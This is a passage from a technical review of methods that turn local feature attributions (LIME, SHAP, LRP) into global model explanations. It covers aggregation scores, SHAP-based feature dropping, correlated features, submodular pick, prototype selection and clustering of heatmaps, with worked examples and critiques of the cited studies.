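
Deleting words to compute AOPC leaves broken sentences, which may cause some of the drop in probability. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) also shows that the highest and lowest possible scores differ between models, so raw scores from different models may not be comparable. Correcting for this changed the ranking of models but not the order of the attribution methods. Comparisons between aggregation functions on a single model should therefore avoid this problem.

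The probabilistic score and the square root have nearly the same AOPC, so the evidence for preferring the probabilistic score comes from the word lists. For non-spam toy reviews, the top words under the average included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square root's top ten included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". Under the probabilistic score, words like "waste" and "price" replaced most of these, although "not", "but" and "it" remained. For positive tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" and "co" were in the square root's top 20 but ranked around 750th under the probabilistic score. However, the top eight words were the same under both functions, in almost the same order. A standard list of function words to ignore would also remove "the" and "it", and Mor and colleagues use such a list to save time.

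They also tried adding words instead of deleting them, by writing short sentences around top-ranked words and appending each one to every document of the opposite class. Appending "It is just a small item" to toy reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, against 8% with "usual" in place of "small". "I bought hand sanitizers" reduced accuracy on tweets by 44%, against 2% without "hand". These results are good evidence that the model relies on "small" and "hand", but they don't favour the probabilistic score, because the square-root score also ranks both words in its top ten.

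A single ranking for the whole dataset may also be too coarse. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) applied Mor and colleagues' aggregation method separately to each type of utterance in a dialogue, and got higher AOPC scores than with one global list.

### Discarding features with a low score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero at every real data point and still change the model's output on real data. A mean absolute SHAP value of zero therefore does not show that the model does not need the feature.

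A model with two features is enough to show it. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2),$$

and let the dataset, which serves as both foreground and background, consist of four points.

| Data point | Model output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals $x_1$ on all four points. The first two points have the same $x_2$ but opposite outputs, so no function of $x_2$ alone could reproduce the model's outputs. Yet the mean absolute SHAP value is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

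To see why, take the point $(1, 0)$. If $x_1$ is added first, its value is 1 while $x_2$ takes its values from the four background rows: 0, 0, 1 and −1. The outputs are 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −1. The average output with nothing known is 0, so $x_1$ contributes −1. If $x_1$ is added second, it raises the average output from 0 to 1 and contributes +1. The two contributions cancel, which hides the effect of $x_1$. This happens because of the outputs of −3 at the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which never occur in the data and so don't affect any real prediction.

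Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming to find their own examples, including one with data on a ring. SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, so a linear program can require a feature's SHAP values to be zero on the real data and search for the outputs that make the feature matter most. Such examples prove that the inference can fail, but they don't show how often it fails for models not designed to break it.

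Someone can design a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes models that Slack and colleagues built to discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

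As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table independently before running Kernel SHAP, then using the shuffled table as both foreground and background. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns, so combinations such as $(1, 1)$ now appear among the points to be explained. In the example, $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2 at $(1, 1)$. Averaging over all nine combinations, each weighted by how often shuffling produces it, gives both features a score of 0.5.

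They prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point that shuffling can produce if and only if the model's output never depends on it at those points. These points include the real data, so such a feature is safe to drop. The proof splits the SHAP value into two parts, $\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ averages the model's output over coalitions that include feature $i$ and $B_i f$ over coalitions that do not. $B_i f$ cannot depend on $x_i$. If the SHAP value is zero at all these points, then $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and cannot depend on $x_i$ either. The hard part is showing that the operation $A_i$ can be undone without bringing $x_i$ back in, which means that $f$ itself does not depend on $x_i$.

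Real scores are rarely exactly zero. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most $\epsilon$ on the shuffled distribution, then some function $g$ that does not use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2\epsilon,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the average is over the shuffled distribution. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an added term for sampling error. It holds whether or not Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP values well, which is useful because its accuracy is hard to establish.

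The bound is weak in practice. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. With 32 features, as in the wastewater study, the score must be below about 0.00024. The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled rows. If the features are strongly related, realistic rows may be a small share of these, and the error of $g$ on them could be much larger than the bound.

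Shuffling can also give a positive score to a feature that affects only impossible combinations, so an analyst may keep it needlessly. The local explanations of shuffled rows describe people who do not exist, so anyone who also wants explanations of real cases needs a second run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better methods exist for selecting features, but they aim to make a common practice sound. An analyst who follows that practice and gets a near-zero score on real data should at least check the score on shuffled data before dropping the feature.

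### Sharing credit between correlated features

Correlated features make the scores harder to interpret, even when no one is using them to decide which features to drop. If two features carry nearly the same information, the credit each one gets depends on whether SHAP replaces left-out features with values drawn from the whole dataset or from their distribution conditional on the known features.

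*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) compares two ways of filling in unknown features, using a model that returns $x_1$. The feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ is a related feature that the model never uses. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree 90% of the time, drawing the unknown values from the whole dataset gives mean absolute SHAP values of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Conditioning on the known features gives 0.34 and 0.20, because knowing $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$ and therefore the output.

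The same thing happens with real data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still rank body mass index as important because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

As with the loan applicant's life-stage column, the version that ignores correlations shows which columns the model uses. The conditional version can help an auditor who suspects that the model uses postcode as a substitute for race, since it can give race some credit even if race is not an input to the formula. Chen and colleagues recommend each version for its own purpose.

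*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used a model that predicts loan defaults to compare SHAP rankings that ignore correlations between features with rankings that account for them. The experiment replaced up to ten of an applicant's features with their average values, in the order of each ranking, and measured the change in predicted risk. The ranking that ignored correlations lowered the risk far more. But the test suited that ranking, because that version of SHAP also simulates changing one feature while leaving related features alone. When one feature of a real applicant changes, related features often change too.

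Adding a redundant column can change the conditional scores even if the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Kumar and colleagues derive the general case for a feature $B$ and its exact copy $C$. For example, in the product model $f = x_A x_B$, where both features are independently −1 or 1, each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of $\tfrac12$. Adding the copy changes the scores to $\tfrac23$ for $A$ and $\tfrac16$ each for $B$ and $C$, so $A$ now ranks first. The scores of $B$ and $C$ sum to only $\tfrac13$, so adding them together does not recover $B$'s original score.

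The version that ignores correlations can instead give different scores to models that make identical predictions. If $B$ and $C$ are copies, models that return $x_B$, $x_C$ and their average all make the same predictions, but their mean absolute SHAP values for the two features are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Each pair of scores is correct for its model, but which of these models training produces may depend on chance.

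Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that feature rankings were unstable when a model was retrained with new random seeds in 68% of 77 public datasets. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees in sequence. The feature that the first tree happens to pick absorbs most of the signal it shares with correlated features, so splitting on those features in later trees adds little. In their analysis, the first-picked feature's score exceeds that of a correlated feature by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This factor is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9, although a version of the formula adjusted to fit experiments gives a smaller one. Random forests build their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

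They also prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it has no ties. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one model unless it ties the features. For interchangeable features, either order is equally likely in any one model. Conditional SHAP does not avoid this problem when the features have equal causal effects.

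Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the mean absolute SHAP values across them, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. Training and explaining 25 models takes 25 times as much computation as doing so for one. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than any particular model. That suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter, but a bank that must explain the one model it uses still needs that model's own scores.

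Even a stable positive score does not show that a model needs a feature. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with independent noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome. But when the Shapley formula divides the explained variance among the features, $X_1$ gets $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ gets $\tfrac56$ and $X_3$ gets $\tfrac{11}{6}$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ get positive scores because the formula averages over every order of adding the features, including those in which they are added before $X_3$. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat choosing a subset of features as a separate problem that a Shapley ranking does not automatically solve.

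When an analyst knows which features belong together, a less computationally demanding option is to treat them as one feature in the SHAP calculation, so that they enter and leave every coalition together. In the product example, $A$ and the pair $\{B, C\}$ then get $\tfrac12$ each, however many copies of $B$ the table contains. Grouping also reduces the number of possible coalitions. But the analyst has to choose the groups in advance, and the results don't show how much the model relies on each feature within a group.

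## Choosing a few representative instances

A feature's average score doesn't show which other features it acts with. Two words can both score highly whether they always appear in the same explanations or never do. Complete rows of the explanation matrix keep this information, but nobody will read a million of them. A global explanation can instead consist of a few rows that represent the rest well. An analyst can choose those rows after explaining every point, or choose the points first and explain only those, which takes far less computation.

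### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues choose after explaining. Their procedure, submodular pick, starts from a budget $B$, the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Combined with LIME, it goes by the name SP-LIME. It looks for $B$ rows that together show the reader as many of the important features as possible. The importance of feature $j$ is the square-root score from the previous section, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$. A set of rows $V$ covers a feature if at least one of the rows gives it a non-zero weight, and the coverage of $V$ is the total importance of the features it covers:

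$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some row } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} \neq 0\big]\; I_j,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The greedy algorithm starts with no rows and keeps adding the row that raises coverage the most, until it has $B$ rows. A toy example from Ribeiro and colleagues has five points and five features, and every non-zero weight is 1. Feature 2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt4 = 2$. Feature 3 appears in two, so its importance is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The other three features appear in one each and have importance 1. The total importance is 6.41.

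| Point | Features used | Coverage on its own | Added coverage after point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | **3.41** | – |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2 | **2** |

With $B = 2$, the algorithm first takes point 2, which ties with point 3. Point 3 then adds nothing, because the reader has already seen both of its features. Point 5 adds 2, which brings the total to 5.41 out of 6.41, but neither chosen point shows the reader feature 1.

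Trying every combination would guarantee the best choice, but there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five rows from 1,000. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve such problems exactly. It is at least as hard as the classic set cover problem, which asks whether some $B$ sets from a collection together include every item. If we treat each row as a set of features, the best $B$ rows reach the full total importance exactly when such a cover exists, so a fast way to find the best rows would also solve set cover quickly.

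The greedy algorithm needs fewer than 5,000 evaluations for the same 1,000 rows, and it always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee rests on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A row never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it:

$$c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S) \;\ge\; c(T \cup \{i\}) - c(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

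In the example, point 1 adds 3 to an empty set but only 1 once point 2 is there.

If the greedy algorithm's current coverage is below the best possible, adding all $B$ rows of the best set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, at least one of those rows would close at least $1/B$ of the gap on its own, and the row the greedy algorithm picks does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/B$ of the gap, and $B$ steps leave at most $(1 - 1/B)^B$ of the original gap, which is always below $1/e$. The guarantee is a little better for small budgets, at 75% of the best coverage for two rows and 65% for ten.

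The greedy algorithm can still miss the best set of points. For example, suppose three points use features {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The third has the highest coverage, 5.66, so the algorithm picks it first and then adds either of the others, for a total of 6.66. Picking the first two instead would have covered all six features, for a total of 7.66.

A larger problem is that coverage is a crude measure of what a reader learns. It counts a feature as fully covered even if its weight in the chosen row is tiny, and it ignores signs. In the explanation matrix for the product model $x_1 x_2$, every row uses both features, so the first row chosen covers both and the others add no coverage. If the program breaks ties at random, the two chosen rows have a one in three chance of having the same signs, in which case the reader doesn't learn that the effects reverse. Giving each feature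 separate columns for positive and negative attributions would fix this case. SHAP values also need trimming, because most are non-zero and a single row could cover almost every feature. LIME avoids this for text by limiting each explanation to $K$ words.

### Tests with simulated and human users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the chosen explanations help someone pick the better of two models when validation accuracy doesn't show which one it is. They added ten artificial features to book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could gain accuracy by using it. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of each class, so it was useless for predicting the class.

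They then trained pairs of random forests with 30 trees each until the two forests in a pair had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies that differed by at least 5%. A simulated user looked at $B$ explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the validation predictions that depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation method and picking method. Its lead over LIME with random picking was large when the user saw only a few explanations.

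This test suits submodular pick very well because the faults are individual features, the simulated user recognises every one on sight, and the procedure is designed to show as many important features as it can. After marking the features, the simulated user also checks the whole validation set, which a person given six explanations can't do.

The human study is therefore better evidence. It compared the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on words like "Posting", with one trained on the posts after removing many of the headers and names that would not help on other text. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of 819 web pages per class (57.3% against 69.0%).

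Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six documents with up to six words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were 100 people for each combination of methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, reports that with LIME, 89% chose correctly when submodular pick selected the documents and 75% when the selection was random. With groups of this size, a 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But guessing would give 50%, so most of the benefit came from having explanations at all.

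In another experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each new classifier, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose with both random picking and submodular pick, but it rose more with submodular pick. After three rounds, people had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random picking. They could have seen at most 300 words, so the explanations of the randomly picked documents probably repeated many words.

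The studies give good support for using submodular pick to find suspicious words and choose between two text classifiers. They don't test whether readers could predict what a model will do with a new document, which would be a harder test of a global explanation. Readers who look for words that seem out of place might also miss a fault in how words combine. The studies compared submodular pick only with random picking, so they don't show whether another method that needs less computation would have done as well.

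### Explaining every point to keep a few

Submodular pick cannot measure a point's coverage until LIME has explained it, so it explains all $n$ points and keeps only $B$ explanations. For the bank with a million loan applications, that meant 2.3 days at a million queries a second. If the bank knew in advance which ten applications to explain, it would need two million queries, which take two seconds. At ten minutes per explanation, as in the 2016 timings for an image network, explaining 1,000 photographs would take almost a week. Explaining only the five that a user might read would take 50 minutes.

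Madsen and colleagues call this a major challenge for the method. They describe a proposal by Sangroya and colleagues to choose the points LIME should explain using formal concept analysis, which groups records by the attributes they share.

By default, the submodular pick routine in the LIME package explains a random sample of 1,000 points and returns five. It explains the full dataset only if the user requests it. An example notebook on nbviewer that explains a random forest's house price predictions uses a sample of only 20 points.

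Sampling makes the amount of computation independent of the size of the dataset, but the selection can only include points from the sample. A pattern that affects one point in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. A pattern that affects one point in twenty has about the same chance of being absent from a sample of 20. The documentation for apricot's *Sample Greedy*, which samples a dataset before making a greedy selection, warns that the result will generally be worse than a selection from all the data. It recommends the routine for massive datasets with a lot of repetition. Sampling is reasonable for an analyst who wants to see a model's usual behaviour, but it is less suitable for finding rare faults, which are often the reason for inspecting a model.

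### Choosing from the inputs alone

Another option is prototype selection, which picks typical data points by comparing all the inputs with one another, without querying the model. An analyst can then run LIME or SHAP on only those points.

The oldest of the common methods, k-medoids, chooses $m$ data points so that every point is as close as possible to one of them. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{z \in Z} D(x_i, z),$$

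where $Z$ is the set of prototypes and $D$ is a distance.

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, instead tries to make the prototypes as a group resemble the dataset as a group. It measures the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a similarity function $k(x, y)$, called a kernel. A common kernel is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If prototype $z_j$ has weight $w_j$, the squared discrepancy is

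$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j} w_j \sum_{i} k(x_i, z_j) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, k(z_i, z_j).$$

The choice of prototypes does not affect the first term. The middle term favours prototypes that are similar to many data points, and the last term penalises prototypes that are similar to each other. MMD-critic gives each of the $m$ prototypes a weight of $1/m$. It also picks "criticisms". *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Jitkrittum, 2017) describes these as atypical points that the prototypes do not cover. They could also be useful for explanation, since a model may behave differently on unusual inputs.

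Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, minimise the same quantity but let the weights differ, as long as none is negative. A prototype's weight then indicates how much of the data it stands for. The ProtoDash algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Add the point $j$ with the highest value of $\mu_j - \sum_{l \in Z} w_l\, k(z_l, x_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the point's average similarity to the whole dataset. The subtraction lowers the score of points that resemble existing prototypes.
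2. Recompute the best weights for all the prototypes chosen so far.

Suppose there are three points, where $a$ and $b$ have a similarity of 0.8 and $c$ has a similarity of 0 to both. The average similarities, counting each point's similarity of 1 to itself, are 0.6 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.33 for $c$. ProtoDash picks $a$ first (tied with $b$) and gives it a weight of 0.6. The score of $b$ then drops to $0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.12$, while the score of $c$ stays at 0.33, so ProtoDash picks $c$ next and gives it a weight of 0.33. The weight of $a$ is almost twice that of $c$ because $a$ represents both itself and $b$.

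Letting the weights differ breaks the diminishing-returns property, because two points can sometimes add more together than the sum of their separate gains. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that the property fails only to a limited degree, which they measure by $\gamma$, the worst-case ratio of the sum of the separate gains to the joint gain. A greedy algorithm that tests each candidate in full then reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best score, which is 63% if $\gamma = 1$ and 39% if $\gamma = 0.5$. ProtoDash has a weaker guarantee because it uses the quick score in step 1 instead of the full test. On a retailer's customer data, it was over three times faster than the full version and almost as accurate.

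In another comparison, on handwritten digits, each method chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images, and a simple classifier then labelled thousands of test images by finding the nearest prototype. When all ten digits were equally common in the test set, k-medoids did slightly better than ProtoDash. As a single digit came to dominate the test set, ProtoDash did much better, because it can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A bank could use this feature to choose past applications, with known outcomes, that represent this year's applicants. ProtoDash was also orders of magnitude faster than k-medoids.

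These tests show that ProtoDash summarises inputs well, but none of them involved explaining a model's predictions, so they don't show whether the explanations of 200 prototypes resemble those of the remaining points. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning (2024)* uses ProtoDash to shrink datasets for deep learning. It runs the algorithm on each class separately, which keeps a common class from crowding out a rare one. An analyst who wants explanations for every class can do the same.

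Comparing inputs also takes time. A million loan applications form about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, more than the number of queries needed to explain them all. Each comparison takes little arithmetic, so the approach still saves a lot of time with a large neural network. With a very simple model, it may save none unless the analyst estimates the average similarities from a sample. The same discrepancy measure is used in distribution compression, the task of finding a small set of points that can replace a whole dataset.

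### Similar inputs that the model treats differently

Prototype selection assumes that points that look alike have similar explanations. This assumption fails when a small change in the input switches the model from one rule to another.

Consider a model with 30 yes/no features, each equally likely to be on or off. One of them is a switch. When it is off, the model uses features 1 and 2, and when it is on, the model uses features 3 and 4. Two points that differ only in the switch agree on 29 features, while two random points agree on about 15. Any of the three methods would treat the pair as near duplicates and would be unlikely to keep both, even though an explanation of one doesn't reveal the rule that applies to the other. Submodular pick would tend to choose both, since their explanations cover different features.

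If a table has 50 columns and the model uses only three, the other 47 largely determine which points look alike. The prototypes may then differ in many ways that don't affect the model and have almost identical explanations, which wastes part of the budget. Rescaling a column, for example by recording income in cents instead of dollars, can also change which points count as similar without changing the model's decisions.

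Adding the model's output as an extra column before choosing prototypes separates similar applicants who get different decisions, provided the column has enough weight in the distance, but it cannot separate applicants who get the same decision for different reasons. It takes one query per point, so a million for the bank instead of 200 billion. An analyst can also choose more prototypes than readers will see, explain them all, and run submodular pick on the explanations. With 100 prototypes, the bank would need 20 million queries, which take 20 seconds at the faster speed.

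Choosing instances after explaining them has its own weakness, because the explanations are noisy. *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, a documentation page for the machine learning toolbox PiML, warns that explanations of two very close points varied greatly in a simulation, and that repeated runs on the same point can also disagree. Different LIME explanations for two similar points therefore don't prove that the model treats them differently. Submodular pick can even select an instance because of noise, since a feature that enters an explanation by accident still counts towards coverage. Running LIME again on the few chosen rows takes little compute and would catch many such accidents.

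Typical inputs without explanations are not enough to reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still did not notice the classifier's serious problems.

### Sampling before the pick in L2GTX

Submodular pick also needs each column to represent the same feature in every row. This works for text, where each column is a word, but a patch in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work and suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour. Time series have a similar problem, because the same peak in a heartbeat can come slightly earlier in one recording than in another.

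Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, adapt the method to classifiers of time series, and keep it affordable by sampling before they explain anything. L2GTX works as follows:

1. Draw 15 series at random from each class, or 30 for larger datasets.
2. Explain each one with LOMATCE, a local method similar to LIME. It alters segments of the series, looks for rises, falls, peaks and troughs in the altered copies, and groups similar events. A weighted linear model then predicts the classifier's output from the number of events in each group.
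3. Merge similar groups from different series, so that, for example, peaks at about the same time and height become one column of the matrix.
4. Choose $B$ series with the greedy algorithm, using the same importance score and coverage function as SP-LIME.
5. Describe each group in the chosen series by the average timing, length or height of its events and how much these vary.

They tested it on six public datasets and two neural networks, a convolutional network (FCN) and a version with an added LSTM. Their fidelity score is the average $R^2$ of the local linear models for the chosen series. An $R^2$ of 1 means the linear model reproduces all the variation in the network's output around a series, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. The table gives the scores for the setting that merges the most groups.

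| Dataset | Series in dataset | Series explained | $R^2$, FCN | $R^2$, LSTM-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 200 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 200 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coffee (spectra of beans) | 48 | 30 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 4,921 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FordB (noisier engine data) | 4,446 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CBF (artificial shapes) | 900 | 90 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

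The saving is largest for FordA, where L2GTX explained about 1% of the series. But the local explanations are only moderately faithful. For the LSTM version on the artificial shapes, the linear models account for only half of the variation in the network's output.

Mekonnen and colleagues put more weight on the stability of the scores. They varied how aggressively step 3 merges groups, and the average $R^2$ changed by at most 0.012 for the FCN and 0.05 for the LSTM version. They conclude that L2GTX can compress the explanations without losing faithfulness. But the score measures the local linear models from step 2, which exist before any merging. Merging can change the score only by changing which series the algorithm chooses in step 4, so a merged description could misrepresent the network badly without affecting the score.

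The descriptions are plausible. For the coffee data, both networks relied on the same part of the spectrum. High peaks there indicated Robusta beans, and a mixture of lower peaks and troughs indicated Arabica. This agrees with what chemists have reported about the two varieties.

The experiments provide less evidence about the submodular choice. Mekonnen and colleagues set $B$ equal to the number of series sampled per class. If the algorithm chooses from all the classes together, as in their pseudocode, it keeps half of the explained series when there are two classes and a third when there are three. If it ran on each class separately, it would keep all of them. Either way, most of the saving comes from the random sample in step 1. The experiments do not include a comparison with $B$ series drawn at random, which would show whether the greedy choice adds anything.

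## Grouping and merging local explanations

A feature's average importance over a dataset may not match its importance for any single input. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, built a dataset with two features, A and B, in which only A predicts the class for half the points and only B for the other half. Averaging the explanations of a model trained on this dataset gives each feature about half the credit. A reader could conclude that the model weighs A and B equally, which is wrong for almost every point.

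Clustering the rows of the explanation matrix can separate the two halves, so that each gets its own description. Another approach merges local surrogate models into a small set that can predict the model's output for new inputs. Comparing these predictions with the model's actual output then tests the global explanation.

### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, cluster explanations to find models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts from local explanations produced by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it in proportion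 to what they contributed, until every pixel has a score. The scores add up to the output and form a heatmap of the image.

One heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, with no coalitions or background rows. That makes LRP far cheaper than Kernel SHAP, but it needs access to the inside of the model. SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, such as "horse".
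2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, 20 by 20 cells in the main experiments.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, about $\log n$ of them for $n$ images. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's number of links.
5. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues, which indicates the number of clusters, and use the eigenvectors to assign heatmaps to clusters.

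Step 5 works because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected parts in the network of links. Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two clusters. If the clusters overlap heavily, the jump disappears and the method gives no clear number of clusters.

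Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On horses it scored 80% in average precision, a standard accuracy measure, against 82% for a neural network, so the scores did not show that the two models worked differently. SpRAy found four clusters in the older model's heatmaps. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and in the remaining two on a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The model no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

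The horse example is weaker evidence for clustering than it seems, because the researchers had already found the tag by reading individual heatmaps. The average heatmap for horses was also bright in the corner where the tag usually sits. The neural network's treatment of aeroplanes is better evidence. The researchers had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy then showed large jumps in the eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and in one of the clusters the network relied on the padding that made the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

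Clustering the photographs themselves would not have been enough. The eigenvalues for the horse photographs showed only one cluster, because the tag covers very few pixels.

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so its clusters depend on where a feature appears as well as what it is. This is probably why the copyright tag produced two clusters, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. A model could also rely on the same object in many different positions without producing any clear cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, suggest instead clustering attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where single units more often represent whole concepts. They used SpRAy to label which images contained a misleading feature, and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or one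 group was very small. The second weakness is serious because people reading heatmaps one at a time are also likely to miss a rare fault.

SpRAy is only partly automatic, since a person still has to interpret each cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by mapping the eigenvectors to two dimensions for visual inspection, instead of reading the number of clusters off the eigenvalues by hand.

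### One central explanation per cluster

Ibrahim and colleagues' global attribution mapping (GAM) is for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning. It first takes the absolute value of every attribution and rescales each explanation to add up to 1, so $(-0.6, 0.2)$ becomes $(0.75, 0.25)$. It then groups the explanations with k-medoids and reports each group's size and its medoid, or most central member. The medoid is the explanation of a real data point, whereas an average of the group might not match the explanation of any point.

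On the dataset with features A and B, GAM split the LIME explanations of 2,000 test points into two groups. One had 953 points and a medoid of 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B, and the other had 1,047 points and a medoid of 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. In a second version of the data, A was the useful feature for 75% of points, and GAM put 72% of points in the group that relied on A.

GAM is sensitive to the local method because clustering cannot correct errors in the explanations it receives. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with integrated gradients, which measures how the output changes along a path from a neutral reference input, GAM split the first dataset into groups of 610 and 1,390, although the true split was even. The result also depended heavily on the choice of reference input.

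The choice of distance is another weak point. GAM compares explanations by how they rank the features, using

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \; \mathbb{1}[\pi \text{ and } \sigma \text{ rank } i \text{ and } j \text{ in opposite orders}],$$

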